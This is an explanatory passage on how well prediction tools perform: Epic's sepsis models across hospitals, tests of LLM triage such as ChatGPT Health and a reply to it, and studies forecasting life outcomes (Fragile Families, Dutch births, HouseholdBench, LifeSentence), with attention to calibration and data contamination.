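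The score dropped from about 0.8 to 0.63 partly because Epic and the researchers measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Singh's team used a definition closer to the official one and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. This part of the gap is a problem with the target variable, as in the care-management algorithm.

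Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence of distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the same model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites several external validations in which the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

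Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a collection of decision trees that Epic trains on each hospital's own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the scores it had produced in daily use for 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

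| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own past patients, so it is unclear from the study how much of the gain came from local data and how much from the better definition or method.

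The sites' cutoffs still differed after local training. A score of 20 was above Michigan's cutoff but well below Emory's, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. The AUCs leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores of such patients. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

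According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

A model with a low AUC can still be useful. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems, ran a randomized trial of Epic's alerts in its emergency department and published it in 2022, before the second version came out. Patients whose doctors could see the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The trial covered only one department, and this summary comes from the hospital's own press release. But the trial shows that an alert can help by getting busy staff to look again, even if the model ranks patients only moderately well.

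### What a language model changes

A general LLM should cope better than the imitation models with some changes in how staff record things. The code for ordinary type 2 diabetes is 250.00 in ICD-9 and E11.9 in ICD-10. The imitation models treated these codes as unrelated columns of data, and the ICD-9 column stopped receiving entries in 2015. An LLM's training text probably included both codes. An LLM can also read doctors' notes, whose wording for the illness changes less than a coding system does.

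An LLM needs no local training sample either, so a small clinic with few past cases can use one immediately. When a new disease appears, a hospital could describe it in the LLM's instructions, while a conventional model has to wait for enough patients with known outcomes. These advantages are plausible, but they don't guarantee accuracy. Without labeled examples, for instance, LLMs matched trained classifiers at predicting cancer deaths but not epilepsy after a head injury. A clinic therefore still has to collect local outcomes to test whether the LLM is accurate for its own patients.

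An LLM also has its own training data, and outsiders rarely know what is in it. Epic's customers could learn that the first model was developed on data from three health systems in 2013–2015, and could compare those patients with their own. A hospital can't make that comparison for a commercial LLM whose training data is undisclosed.

Secret training data also makes test results harder to trust. If the test questions and answers were on the internet, the model may have learned them during training, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model answers 75% of new cases correctly but 95% of those it has seen before. If it has seen 40% of the test cases, its measured accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%. A hospital using the model on new patients would then get 75% accuracy instead of 83%, even if its patients are just like the ones in the test.

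Researchers can keep test cases out of a model's training data by writing new ones, keeping them private, or using patients who arrive after the model's training ended. A public test avoids the problem only for models trained before the test appeared. The best-known test of LLM triage, described next, took place in January 2026, and the researchers published their cases and answers in February. If a later model does well on those cases, it may be better at triage, or its training data may have included the answers.

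### ChatGPT Health and written cases

The earliest tests of ChatGPT's triage were small. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* lists one with 30 cases and another with 50. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, on January 7, 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

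They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 resulting cases in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

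- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: make an appointment with a doctor in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians on the research team set the reference standard by independently assigning levels based on clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level as correct for half of the cases and either of two neighboring levels for the other half.

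Among cases with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time for level B and 77% for C, but only 35% for A, the least urgent level, and 48% for D, the emergency level. It under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses by recommending a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the responses that should have been A, mostly by one level. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be rare in the training data.

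The 52% comes from two conditions, each in two versions. One was an asthma attack that an inhaler had not relieved, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. Including those responses in the main test would have made the under-triage rate 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the service under-triages its users' emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

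In mild (level-A) cases, 95% of ChatGPT Health's responses over-triaged the patient when it had only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when it also had measurements. For example, it always told a patient with a sore throat and a negative strep test to stay at home, but in most variants without the test result it advised seeing a doctor. People at home rarely have such results, so a service evaluated on hospital records could send many more of them to a doctor than the evaluation suggested.

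Some details changed the response when they shouldn't have. For a patient with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method, a crisis line banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. In cases with two acceptable levels, comments from friends or family increased how often the recommended level changed, from 3% to 13% of responses, although most of the new answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out an important effect.

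### The reply

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52% is due in large part to how the test asked for answers. The prompt required the model to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message, and ask no questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

They gave one variant of each of the same 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others put the same facts in a patient's own words. A physician checked these rewrites. The models answered either with a letter or in prose, which two LLM judges converted into a letter. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency cases counted as D. Where there are two numbers, the judges disagreed.

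| | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's words, letter | Patient's words, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with lab results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
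| Emergency under-triage | 17% | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all 60 cases | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% |

The prose answers typically told people with ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. They did not tell people to wait. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often scored this advice as C, "within 24–48 hours". The scale has no level for "today", which falls between that and "now". Of the same six answers, one judge counted one as an emergency referral and the other counted five.

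Each format required a new response from the model, so the experiment can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. But it does show that an under-triage rate means little unless you know which format produced it.

The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier tested models on 17 scenarios of their own. In an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose D (emergency care) in 25 responses when it had to pick a letter, but it recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. The researchers first concluded that models triaged better in natural conversation. They dropped that claim after the larger test, in which prose answers to patients' own words did slightly worse than answers to the original prompt.

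The reply doesn't rule out under-triage by ChatGPT Health, which the researchers couldn't use in Australia. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four emergency variants.

A deeper disagreement is about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. Three physicians had agreed closely on the reference standard, but a fourth, who audited answers for the reply, did not think that going to the emergency department was the only defensible advice for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls to 5 of 32 responses, or 16%.

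Both tests also stop after one message. In the reply, 60% of the prose answers to rewritten cases made the urgency depend on information the model hadn't been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. A nurse on a telephone line would wait for the patient's answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with several turns, in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance.

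Newer models have done better on other written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
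| Under-triage in high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |

These rates are far below 52%, but the cases differ, so they don't show how much the models have improved. The choice of model still matters, and all three made more dangerous errors when the stakes were higher.

### Real patients and the reference standard

Real patients' cases are not written to have a clear answer. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 on about 1,500 children in emergency care. The reference standard was a physician's rating on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. ChatGPT 4o matched the physician's rating for 76% of the children, while the nurses matched it for 53% and Grok 3 matched it for 47%.

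ChatGPT 4o's ratings agreed with the physicians' more often than the nurses' ratings did. This is evidence of better triage only to the extent that the physicians' ratings were correct. If the study had used the nurses' ratings as the standard instead, a model that agreed with the physicians about every child would have scored 53%.

Matching a clinician's urgency rating is also a different task from predicting who will get worse. A child with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home well the same day. A patient with slow-growing cancer may die within a year but doesn't need to see a doctor tonight. The lower levels of the index depend partly on how many tests and treatments a patient is likely to need. An LLM could therefore match the ratings perfectly but forecast deaths poorly, or the reverse.

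Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. Like the families that received services, patients whom staff treat first may do well because of it and so look lower-risk in the records than they were. Some recorded outcomes depend on what clinicians noticed. The definition used to test Epic's second version counts only patients for whom staff ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis they never treated. A good test of triage would check both whether clinicians think the urgency was right given what anyone could have known at the time and whether the patients rated less urgent came to harm while they waited.

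### Patients typing for themselves

In all these tests, somebody else had organized the facts. People who use a chatbot at home have to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do with the advice. In a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs working alone with members of the public using them. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice even when it is correct.

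This is another form of distribution shift, in which the model receives a partial description of the same medical problem instead of a complete one. The rewrites in the reply changed the language but kept every fact, so they can't be used to measure the effect of missing information. For a service that patients use directly, accuracy on complete case descriptions probably overstates accuracy in practice. The gap is probably smaller for a tool that reads a nurse's notes, because the nurse has already asked the patient for much of the missing information.

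*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on both *Nature Medicine* studies, argues that the real test of such tools will be how they perform in live triage, where human clinicians still have the advantage. The MetroHealth trial is a good model for that test. An emergency department could randomly assign patients to ordinary triage or to triage in which the nurse also sees an LLM's rating, then compare waiting times, missed emergencies and deaths. Neither the ChatGPT Health test nor the reply to it could measure these outcomes, because the patients were invented.

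### When the supplier replaces the model

Epic's first model kept the same weights while the hospitals around it changed. An LLM that runs on a supplier's computers can also change while the hospital stays the same. The hospital's test results then apply to a version it no longer uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues used ChatGPT Health through its website, where users can't control the settings, and they warn that updates may change its behavior.

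A newer model is not necessarily better for a given use. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Instant got 74.2% of the rewritten cases right when answering in prose, and GPT-5.4 got 81.7%. With the original prompt and answering with a letter, GPT-5.3 Instant got 81.7% and GPT-5.4 got 80.8%. The second gap could be chance, and GPT-5.4 was also set to reason at length, so the model version was not the only difference. Still, a hospital that upgraded could see a clear improvement or none, depending on how it asks the question.

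Changes to the settings or instructions can matter as much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% when the researchers added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon the patient needs care. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a hospital should retest a model after changing its prompt, as it would for a new version.

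Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model in a new setting before clinicians see its output. The four health systems in the Epic study kept the old version running in the background after they switched to the new one. A hospital switching between LLM versions could similarly run both on recent cases and have clinicians review those where the outputs differ.

A hospital would need many cases to tell whether a new model version under-triages emergencies more often than the old one. Suppose the old version under-triages 5% of emergencies and the new one 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 430 emergencies per version if it tested each version on different patients. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces that number, but four emergency cases, as in the ChatGPT Health test, are far too few.

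A hospital can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloadable model on its own computers, or by using a supplier that keeps old versions available. The model then stays as the hospital tested it, but it has no information about diseases and treatments that appeared after its training unless someone describes them in its instructions.

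## How far life outcomes can be predicted

Even if an LLM read every file correctly, every applicant was honest and the setting was familiar, it could still forecast badly. A person's next few years depend partly on events that haven't happened yet and on facts that nobody recorded. Wang and colleagues include these limits to prediction among their seven critiques.

The limits apply to forecasts, such as whether an employee will stay for a year or a child will come to harm. They matter less when an LLM grades a current skill, such as whether an applicant can write working code. But employers usually want that grade to predict how well the applicant will code later, so it is still partly a forecast.

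### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of forecasting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. It used data from a study of several thousand children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the families around the birth and again when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship (such as trouble paying bills), using the data collected up to age 9.

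*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) reports that 160 research groups tried to predict life outcomes, with 12,942 variables to choose from. The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% of the variation in grit, or perseverance. They were only modestly better than those from a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

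These percentages are values of R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is what happened to a person, ŷ is the model's prediction for that person, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions give 1, predictions as accurate as the average give 0, and predictions less accurate than the average give a negative number.

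R² can make a model sound more accurate than it is because the formula squares the errors. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, a model reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by only 1 − √(1 − R²). The best teams' predictions of grades had an R² of 0.20, so their typical error was about 11% smaller (1 − √0.80).

### Nearly 500 outcomes

Six outcomes are a small sample, and others might have been easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, in areas such as health, money, school and friendships. They fitted up to 15,160 models for each outcome, chose the best one, and tested it on families not used in the selection, so that a lucky fit would not inflate its score. On the outcomes that both projects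 covered, their models did about as well as the best entries in the Challenge.

The median R² was 0.03. A model with that R² has a typical error only about 1.5% smaller than guessing the average would, since √0.97 is about 0.985. If guessing the average is typically off by $30,000, the model is typically off by about $29,550. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model was no better than guessing the average.

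Suppose 10% of families will lose their home, and a well-calibrated model predicts this yes-or-no outcome with the same R² of 0.03. Its predictions would typically be only about 5 percentage points above or below 10%. An agency could use them to direct help toward families at somewhat higher risk, but it could not tell which families would lose their homes.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict:

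| Outcome at age 15 | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married to each other | 0.63 | 39% |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 38% |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 36% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 1.5% |

Most of these change slowly or follow a regular course, and the earlier interviews had recorded nearly the same thing. A model that used only a child's sex predicted height with an R² of 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, it matched the winning model. Composite measures, which combine several answers, were also slightly easier to predict than single answers, probably because chance differences between the answers partly cancel out.

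Complex models added little. The winner's median gain in R² over a model that used only the single most closely related variable was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. An institution considering a complicated tool, with or without an LLM, should therefore check how much better it predicts than a model based on one obvious fact about the person.

The results come from 2,121 families, half of the available sample, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. They tested no LLMs. They predicted outcomes six years ahead, while public agencies often predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. However, their test involved no distribution shift, since the training and test families came from the same cohort and years.

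*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cautions against concluding from the Challenge that lives are inherently unpredictable, because some outcomes might be much easier to forecast with data on more people and more informative variables. A competition in the Netherlands provided data with both of these improvements.

### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 competition in which 147 researchers used information from 2020 and earlier to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Births make a good test because governments record them accurately and researchers already know a lot about what influences them.

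The competition used two sources of data. Government registers covered about 6 million people and described their families, income, education, jobs and homes, in most cases back to the mid-1990s. They also identified people's relatives, neighbors and colleagues. A separate survey had known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it covered subjects such as health, values and whether they wanted a child.

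The main score was F1, which combines precision, the share of predicted births that happened, with recall, the share of actual births that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, which gives an F1 of 0.59. It used boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. About 15% of people in the registers had a child during the three years, so among 1,000 of them the model would do roughly this:

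| | Had a child | Did not have a child |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a child | 96 | 79 |
| Model predicted no child | 54 | 771 |

It would identify 96 of the 150 people who had a child. It would also wrongly flag 79 people who did not, almost half of everyone it flagged. Its predictions would be correct for 87% of people, compared with 85% for simply predicting that nobody would have a child.

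Its AUC was 0.89, higher than any of the published figures for HireVue's assessments. A model with an AUC this high will usually rank someone who had a child above someone who didn't, but it can still make many mistakes when it has to give a yes-or-no answer about each person.

### An LLM in the competition

Two teams applied language-modeling methods to the registers. One trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of coded events. The other built Cruijff, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open LLM from 2024. This team turned each person's records into a "book of life", a plain-language biography of up to about three pages. Both models reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the boosted trees' 0.59.

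Even Cruijff's 0.57 overstates what the LLM contributed. The team had first run a boosted-tree model on the tables and added its predicted probability to each biography as a short phrase. The team attributes most of the score to this prediction, and in its tests a version without the phrase did worse. A separate account, *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes* (Satish, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), reports that Cruijff was more accurate than a simple demographic model when given only the biographies. The LLM could therefore extract useful information from the biographies, but it added little to the boosted-tree model's prediction.

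The model's size and age limit what this shows about LLMs in general. The biographies also left out most of each person's records because memory and processing time were limited. A larger model that read whole files might do better. But very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues also found that combining the models' predictions didn't help, though it should have if the models had been making different mistakes.

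The register model's accuracy improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases. The survey model, trained on about 1,000 people, reached a higher F1 of 0.76, partly because births were more common in its sample, where 22% of people had a child. After the researchers adjusted for this, its F1 fell to 0.63, and the margin of error was wide because the test included only 395 people. However, the survey model had smaller errors when both models predicted births for the same people.

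Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. A model that used only whether and when someone wanted a child had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of submitted models beat it. This supports the case for LLM agents that question people, such as AI interviewers. But unlike the survey respondents, a job applicant who intends to leave after six months has a reason to hide that plan.

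### Chance and missing information

The remaining errors could come from missing information, which better data could fix, or from chance, which no model can predict. Two couples with identical records might both start trying for a child in January 2021. If one conceives in the first month and the other in the third year, perhaps only the first will have a baby before the end of 2023.

Sivak and colleagues estimated how much error this kind of chance would cause by itself:

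1. They created a simulated population from real survey respondents, keeping each person's age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child within three years.
2. People with a partner who wanted a child started trying at once. The simulation drew their fertility, the month of conception and the outcome of the pregnancy at random, using rates from medical research.
3. Nobody else had a child, except for a few people with partners whose contraception failed at random.
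4. A simple model then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and wishes, the only personal facts that mattered in the simulation.

The model had complete information about each simulated person, so its remaining errors came from chance. If contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, the model's F1 score was 0.96 for the register population and 0.94 for the survey population. If contraceptive failure caused all unplanned births, about 17% of births in the Netherlands, the scores were 0.88 and 0.86.

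The best register model scores 0.59, far below even the lower ceiling, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of its errors. Missing data may not explain all the rest. In the simulation, nobody separates, loses a job or changes their mind, and in real life many such events may be just as hard to foresee. The true ceiling is therefore probably lower, although medical or genetic data might raise it by predicting some of what the simulation treats as chance.

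The simulated ceiling also assumes that the model has data on everyone's wishes, which the registers don't record, so it doesn't show how much better an LLM could do with the registers alone. The survey model had that information and came closer to the ceiling, at 0.76 against 0.86 in the less favorable case, and the margins of error overlap. Further progress would still be hard, because the survey model would need to raise its recall from 66% to at least 83% without losing precision, and all the rounds of the competition together raised it by 8 points.

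A similar calculation for job performance or child abuse would be much harder, because nobody has comparable rates for the chance events involved. So an institution in those fields can't easily tell how much more accurate its tool could become.

### Studies that favor language models

Cruijff was a small model, and current LLMs do better. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs on 32 prediction tasks from six US household surveys, including what a family would spend, whether an unemployed person would find work, and whether a renter would buy a home. The LLMs received a household's history and recent economic conditions but no training on the tasks. The study compared them with XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, trained separately on each task.

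XGBoost still had the best average rank across the tasks, at 3.4, but Claude Fable 5.1 was close behind at 3.8, and the gap could be due to chance. On tasks with numerical answers, XGBoost's errors were 19% smaller than those of a rule that assumed nothing would change, and Fable 5.1's were 12% smaller. The LLMs did about as well on data released after their training ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain their results.

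A strong LLM can therefore now predict nearly as well as XGBoost, a model trained on past records. But the same kind of method made many errors in the Dutch competition, so matching XGBoost does not make individual lives easy to predict.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller LLM on more than 100,000 examples and averaged 16 of its predictions for each case. It slightly outperformed Fable 5.1 on the kinds of numerical task included in its fine-tuning. On numerical tasks about responses to policies and shocks, which were not included, it improved but was still worse than assuming no change. Fine-tuning, like the training of older tools, helped most where outcome records existed.

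In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for language models. They fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter LLM on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a long-running German survey and tested it on another 13,000. In the main test, they gave the model a person's life history up to a random point, and it predicted the next event, such as a job change, a marriage or a diagnosis, and the person's age at the time.

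| | LifeSentence | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct type and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Average error in age when the type was correct | 1.15 years | 1.78 years |

The improvement is mostly in timing. When LifeSentence got the type of event right, it also got the age right 57% of the time, compared with 26% for XGBoost. An LLM's background knowledge plausibly helps, because it includes facts such as how long an apprenticeship usually lasts.

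The test is easier than most decisions about people in one respect, because it reveals that another event is coming. Some events also follow fixed rules. Military service has to end after it starts, and the researchers assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without an earlier retirement on record. Predicting such events correctly is little evidence that a model can predict whether a particular applicant will quit this year.

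*LABOR-LLM* (Athey, Brunborg and colleagues, 2024) gave language models a task closer to hiring. The models had to predict which of 335 occupations a worker would have at the next survey, based on the worker's career so far. The researchers rewrote survey records as résumé-like text and fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2, an older LLM, on it. They compared these mainly with CAREER, a specialized model trained on about 23 million résumés and then fine-tuned on the surveys.

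The models were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely jobs the model's prediction is spread across. Lower is better, and blind guessing gives 335. On the largest survey, the better fine-tuned LLM scored 8.31 and CAREER scored 8.62. Without fine-tuning, the smaller Llama 2 scored 362, worse than blind guessing, partly because it produced job titles that weren't on the list. A newer Llama model with the list of titles and ten example résumés in its prompt scored about 16. Predictions based on counts of how often people moved between each pair of jobs scored about 15.

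The fine-tuned LLM was better than CAREER at predicting which occupation a worker would have next, but only slightly better at predicting whether the worker would change occupation at all. Its AUC for the second task was 0.781, against 0.776 for CAREER. In 1,000 pairs of workers, each with one who changed occupation and one who stayed, the LLM would rank about five more pairs correctly. An employer worried about people leaving would gain very little by using it instead of CAREER.

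### When text contains something new

Cruijff, LifeSentence and LABOR-LLM all use text that researchers made from tables. Turning a table into sentences adds no facts about the person, so any gain has to come from what the LLM has already learned about the words. When Athey and colleagues replaced job titles with codes, such as "job_045" for "Cashiers", the fine-tuned model became much less accurate. An LLM that has learned what job titles mean can treat similar occupations alike even if the training data contain few people in each.

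People's own writing can contain facts that tabular data lacks. In 1969, researchers asked 11-year-olds in a British study to imagine they were 25 and write about their lives. Wolfram used these essays, of about 250 words each, to predict the highest level of education the children reached by age 33. An OpenAI model turned each essay into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and Wolfram trained conventional statistical models on these numbers and other measures of the writing, such as vocabulary and spelling.

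| Information used | R² for education by age 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Family background, including parents' education and social class | 0.18–0.19 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Childhood essay | 0.26 |
| Teacher's ratings at age 11 | 0.29 |
| Essay, teacher's ratings and genetic scores together | 0.38 |

Predictions of education from one short essay, made more than 20 years ahead, reached an R² of 0.26. That is better compared with 0.19 than with the median of 0.03, because education was easier to predict from ordinary background facts than most outcomes in the American study. Teachers' ratings, which fit in an ordinary table, did slightly better than the essay, so new evidence about the child didn't have to be text to help. An essay is also a sample of schoolwork, so it shows some of the skills that schools later reward.

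The gain also depended on the kind of outcome. The essays predicted reading ability at 16 with an R² of 0.58, but scholastic motivation with an R² of only 0.08 and anxious or withdrawn behavior with 0.03. An employer that asks for an essay may therefore learn much more about how well an applicant writes than about how hard they will work.

Even with the combined R² of 0.38, the typical error is only about 21% smaller. The children also had nothing to gain from a particular answer, whereas pupils applying to a school that selected by essay would have a reason to write whatever scored well. The result therefore supports using LLMs to read evidence that tables leave out, such as caseworkers' notes, more than asking people for essays and scoring them.

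### Probabilities that match what happens

A tool that can't forecast individuals accurately can still be useful if its probabilities are well calibrated. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* tested 17 LLMs available in 2024 and found that most did not give well-calibrated probabilities. In the main task, each model received ten facts about a person from US census data and had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

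The errors depended on the model's training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave probabilities too close to 50%. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. When choosing between two answers, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B was overconfident by 22 percentage points on average, while the base version was underconfident by 7. Both versions ranked people equally well, so a test of ranking would not have revealed the difference.

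The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability that people earned more than $50,000 and the share who did. For example, if a group's average stated probability was 90% but only 60% of the group earned more than $50,000, the gap would be 30.

| Model | Probability taken from a choice of two answers | Model asked for a number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 | 5 |
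| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 27 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 20 | 27 |
| XGBoost, trained on 1.5 million people | 0 | 0 |

The benefit of asking for a number varied widely between models. The best-calibrated model also changed from one task to another, so an institution can't assume that a model that did well on another task will do well on its own.

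Scores can be well calibrated overall and still be too high or too low for particular groups. In the worst case, Mixtral gave Black people scores 17 points lower on average than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most of the other models showed smaller differences. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful, because a model that gave every applicant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't separate higher-risk applicants from lower-risk ones.

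Prediction is difficult partly because a probability only makes sense for a particular population. The same applicant may have a different chance of staying a year at a call center than at a law firm. A conventional model learns the base rate from its training data, but an LLM has to infer it from the prompt. An employer that knows its own turnover rate could put it in the prompt, then compare the LLM's predictions with whether its hires stay the year.

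These models are old, and current models don't make exactly the same errors. Fine-tuning on real outcomes seems to help. The LLM fine-tuned by Athey and colleagues was better calibrated than CAREER on whether people would change occupation, even though CAREER was designed with particular focus on that question. But fine-tuning requires outcome records, and it doesn't guarantee usable probabilities. LifeSentence predicts one future for each person, and Liu, Xi and colleagues write that it needs reliable estimates of uncertainty before anyone applies it to individuals.

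### Predictions drawn toward typical lives

Current models still tend to predict the usual outcome too often. In one task set by Huang and colleagues, about half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted this outcome for 94% to 100% of all the workers, and did not identify anyone who left the labor force.

Other 2026 studies found a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* compared predictions from six leading LLMs with survey answers from 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The models' predictions of life satisfaction varied much less than people's own answers. *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* used data from the Fragile Families study to test three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The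 models predicted education at age 22 for 1,949 people. They favored the most common levels of education and predicted too few very high or very low levels. They also predicted too few cases in which children ended up with a different level of education from their parents.

Some of this compression is correct, because good predictions made from limited information should vary less than real lives do. At an R² of 0.20, well-calibrated predictions have a standard deviation less than half that of the outcomes. A model that has to give one answer should also choose the most likely one each time. If every unemployed worker had a 55% chance of remaining unemployed, the best single guess for each would be "still unemployed". Reporting the probability instead would show that this guess was barely better than a coin flip.

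The reasoning models' written reasoning suggests some causes of the compression. These models used few factors, relied heavily on recent information and on facts closely related to education, and tended toward moderate answers. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and models that didn't reason in writing showed the same compression. Some of these tendencies may be sensible for prediction, since one closely related fact did almost as well as a complex model for most of the 484 outcomes, but they are poorly suited to explaining why one person's life turned out differently from another's.

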